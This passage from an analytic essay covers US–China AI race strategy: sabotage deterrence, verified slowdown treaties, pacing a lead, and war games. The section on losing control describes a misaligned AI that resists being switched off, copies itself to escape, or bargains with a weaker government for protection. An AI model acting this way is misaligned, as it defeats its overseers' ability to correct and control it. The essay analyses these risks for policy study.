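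The threat also has to be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't fight to prevent it. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either government might take a similar risk if it clearly saw an intelligence explosion under way in the other country. They cite analysts on both sides, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work.

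Deterrence of this kind is least reliable when nobody knows which activity will trigger an attack. A leader may provoke an attack by accident, or a rival may attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs much of what a treaty needs, including agreed limits and a way to monitor compliance.

### Verified limits

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty fanciful. He argues that by the time both governments take superintelligence seriously enough to want limits, they will also believe that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. Either could break out of the agreement and win before the other reacted.

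Kokotajlo's team has since published a plan for such an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries keep improving AI, but slowly. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, said the transition should take many years, maybe a decade, instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in this scenario the two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The economy would still roughly double every year.

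Computing power would be easiest to verify, because big data centres are hard to hide and inspectors could check what the chips were doing if both governments let them in. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the necessary monitoring, and warn that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty based on counting chips would then stop working, though it could have gained years before that.

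The danger of a breakout depends on how far a cheat can get before inspectors catch it. Suppose superintelligence is twelve months of unrestricted work away, and inspectors detect cheating within two months. The other side then has at least ten months to respond, and the cheat has gained little. But if the treaty allows research to continue until superintelligence is one month away, detection within two months is too late. So Aschenbrenner's objection is much stronger against a late treaty than an early one.

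A state that won the race would need verification too. Aguirre points out that getting obedient AGI first isn't enough, because the winner must also stop everyone else from building it. It would have to find hidden projects in a hostile country for as long as it wanted to stay dominant, and that is harder than monitoring a country that has agreed to inspections.

Governments could also share safety methods without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the United States was also safer if Soviet officers couldn't launch weapons on their own. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a similar reason to share safety methods.

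### Keeping a lead while slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposes that democracies slow AI development, but only by as much as they are ahead of China. If they slowed more than that, he argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could take the lead, neglect safety, and perhaps be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

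Aschenbrenner had made a related argument two years earlier. He thought a two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He hoped the United States would then use its position to impose safety rules on everyone else.

Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would wait while America pulled ahead, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. The lead is also hard to measure. Judging by past releases, China is roughly seven months behind, but if Chinese developers automated their research during an American pause and tripled their pace, they would catch up in a little over two months.

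The most detailed reply to Amodei is *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. Chinese cyber weapons that the United States could neither detect nor recover from would be a serious danger whichever country's models ranked higher, whereas a slightly better general model might make no difference.

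He also objects that a better model doesn't produce drones by itself. Somebody has to mine the minerals, run the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the battlefield. This is a good argument against the idea that America's lead in models will bring it victory, but it partly supports Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead. China has the larger manufacturing base, so a Chinese developer with the best model could put it into mass-produced weapons sooner than an American one could.

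Bauschard also worries about how China would see a large American lead. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. If so, a bigger lead would not always make the United States safer.

His last major objection is that Amodei warns about AI escaping human control but assumes, when he turns to China, that AI will obey the state that built it. It is unfair to call this a contradiction, because Amodei says explicitly that Chinese projects would run the risk of misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) and could dominate democracies if they avoided misalignment. A person can fear both outcomes, but they cannot both happen in full at once, since a state that has lost control of its AI cannot use it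 to rule the world.

### When control passes to the AI

Aguirre thinks a race between states can end in four ways: somebody stops it, by agreement or by force; one side wins and prevents the others from continuing; the racers destroy one another's capacity to race; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. He expects that any side about to win would provoke an attack, and that racers who reached superintelligence together would lose control of it. He concludes that without an agreement, a race ends either in catastrophic war or with AI as the winner.

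Aguirre reasons that nuclear-armed states will attack a rival's AI whether or not it is under control, because an uncontrolled AI threatens everyone and a controlled one threatens its owner's enemies. But a strong motive to attack doesn't make an attack certain. American officials considered preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme and decided against it. Aguirre also expects hostile states that both control extremely powerful AI to go to war, although the United States and the Soviet Union pointed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other for decades without fighting directly. His list leaves little room for such a stand-off, which is what one would expect if AI proved powerful but not decisive.

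His argument about control applies even without a war. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. She could approve their proposals but not follow what they were doing. The gap with a superintelligence would be far wider, and he compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors.

Rendall and colleagues explain why such an AI might not keep obeying its developers. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more power and is not switched off. An AI that wanted to escape could copy itself, or offer a weaker government its help in exchange for protection. In a race, developers have less time to detect such goals and a strong reason to ignore warning signs. In the 2023 survey of AI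 researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

It remains very uncertain how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Aguirre's claim that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact" is much stronger than that evidence supports. People already use systems they don't fully understand, and an AI that wanted to be corrected might help them supervise it.

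Even a moderate risk of losing control of the AI makes one state less likely to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that an intelligence explosion, which does most to widen a lead, also makes loss of control more likely. Suppose that with slow progress the leader has a 30 percent chance of building a decisive AI and a 90 percent chance of controlling it if it does. Its chance of winning is then 27 percent. If an explosion raises the chance of building one to 60 percent but lowers the chance of controlling it to 50 percent, the leader's chance of winning rises only to 30 percent. The chance that it builds a decisive AI that nobody controls rises from 3 percent to 30 percent.

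These numbers are made up, but they show why people who expect an intelligence explosion can't simply assume it would favour the leading state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### What war games can test

Officials and researchers also use war games to study these decisions. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants took roles such as the American president, the head of the leading AI company, the Chinese leadership and the AI itself. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, teams run governments and companies that invest in research and negotiate with one another. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) summarised what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races were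 destabilising, and cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. Players repeatedly made international agreements that came under strain.

Those negotiations suggest that human players who start as competitors don't always race to the end, although players who gamble with a country in a game lose nothing in real life. The facilitators' recollections are also less reliable than a planned experiment with a fixed scenario and recorded moves would be.

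The games cannot show that AI would be decisive, because their designers choose what AI can do. *Intelligence Rising* contains a tree of technologies that leads to radically transformative AI, so players who race towards it are responding to an incentive the designers built in. RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise casts players as senior American officials during an attack by AI agents, so it assumes that AI agents can mount one. A player can order a strike on a data centre, but the organisers decide whether the strike stops the rival's project. A game could test the single-endgame claim more directly if some groups played under rules that made superintelligence decisive and others under rules in which nuclear deterrence held, without being told which rules applied.
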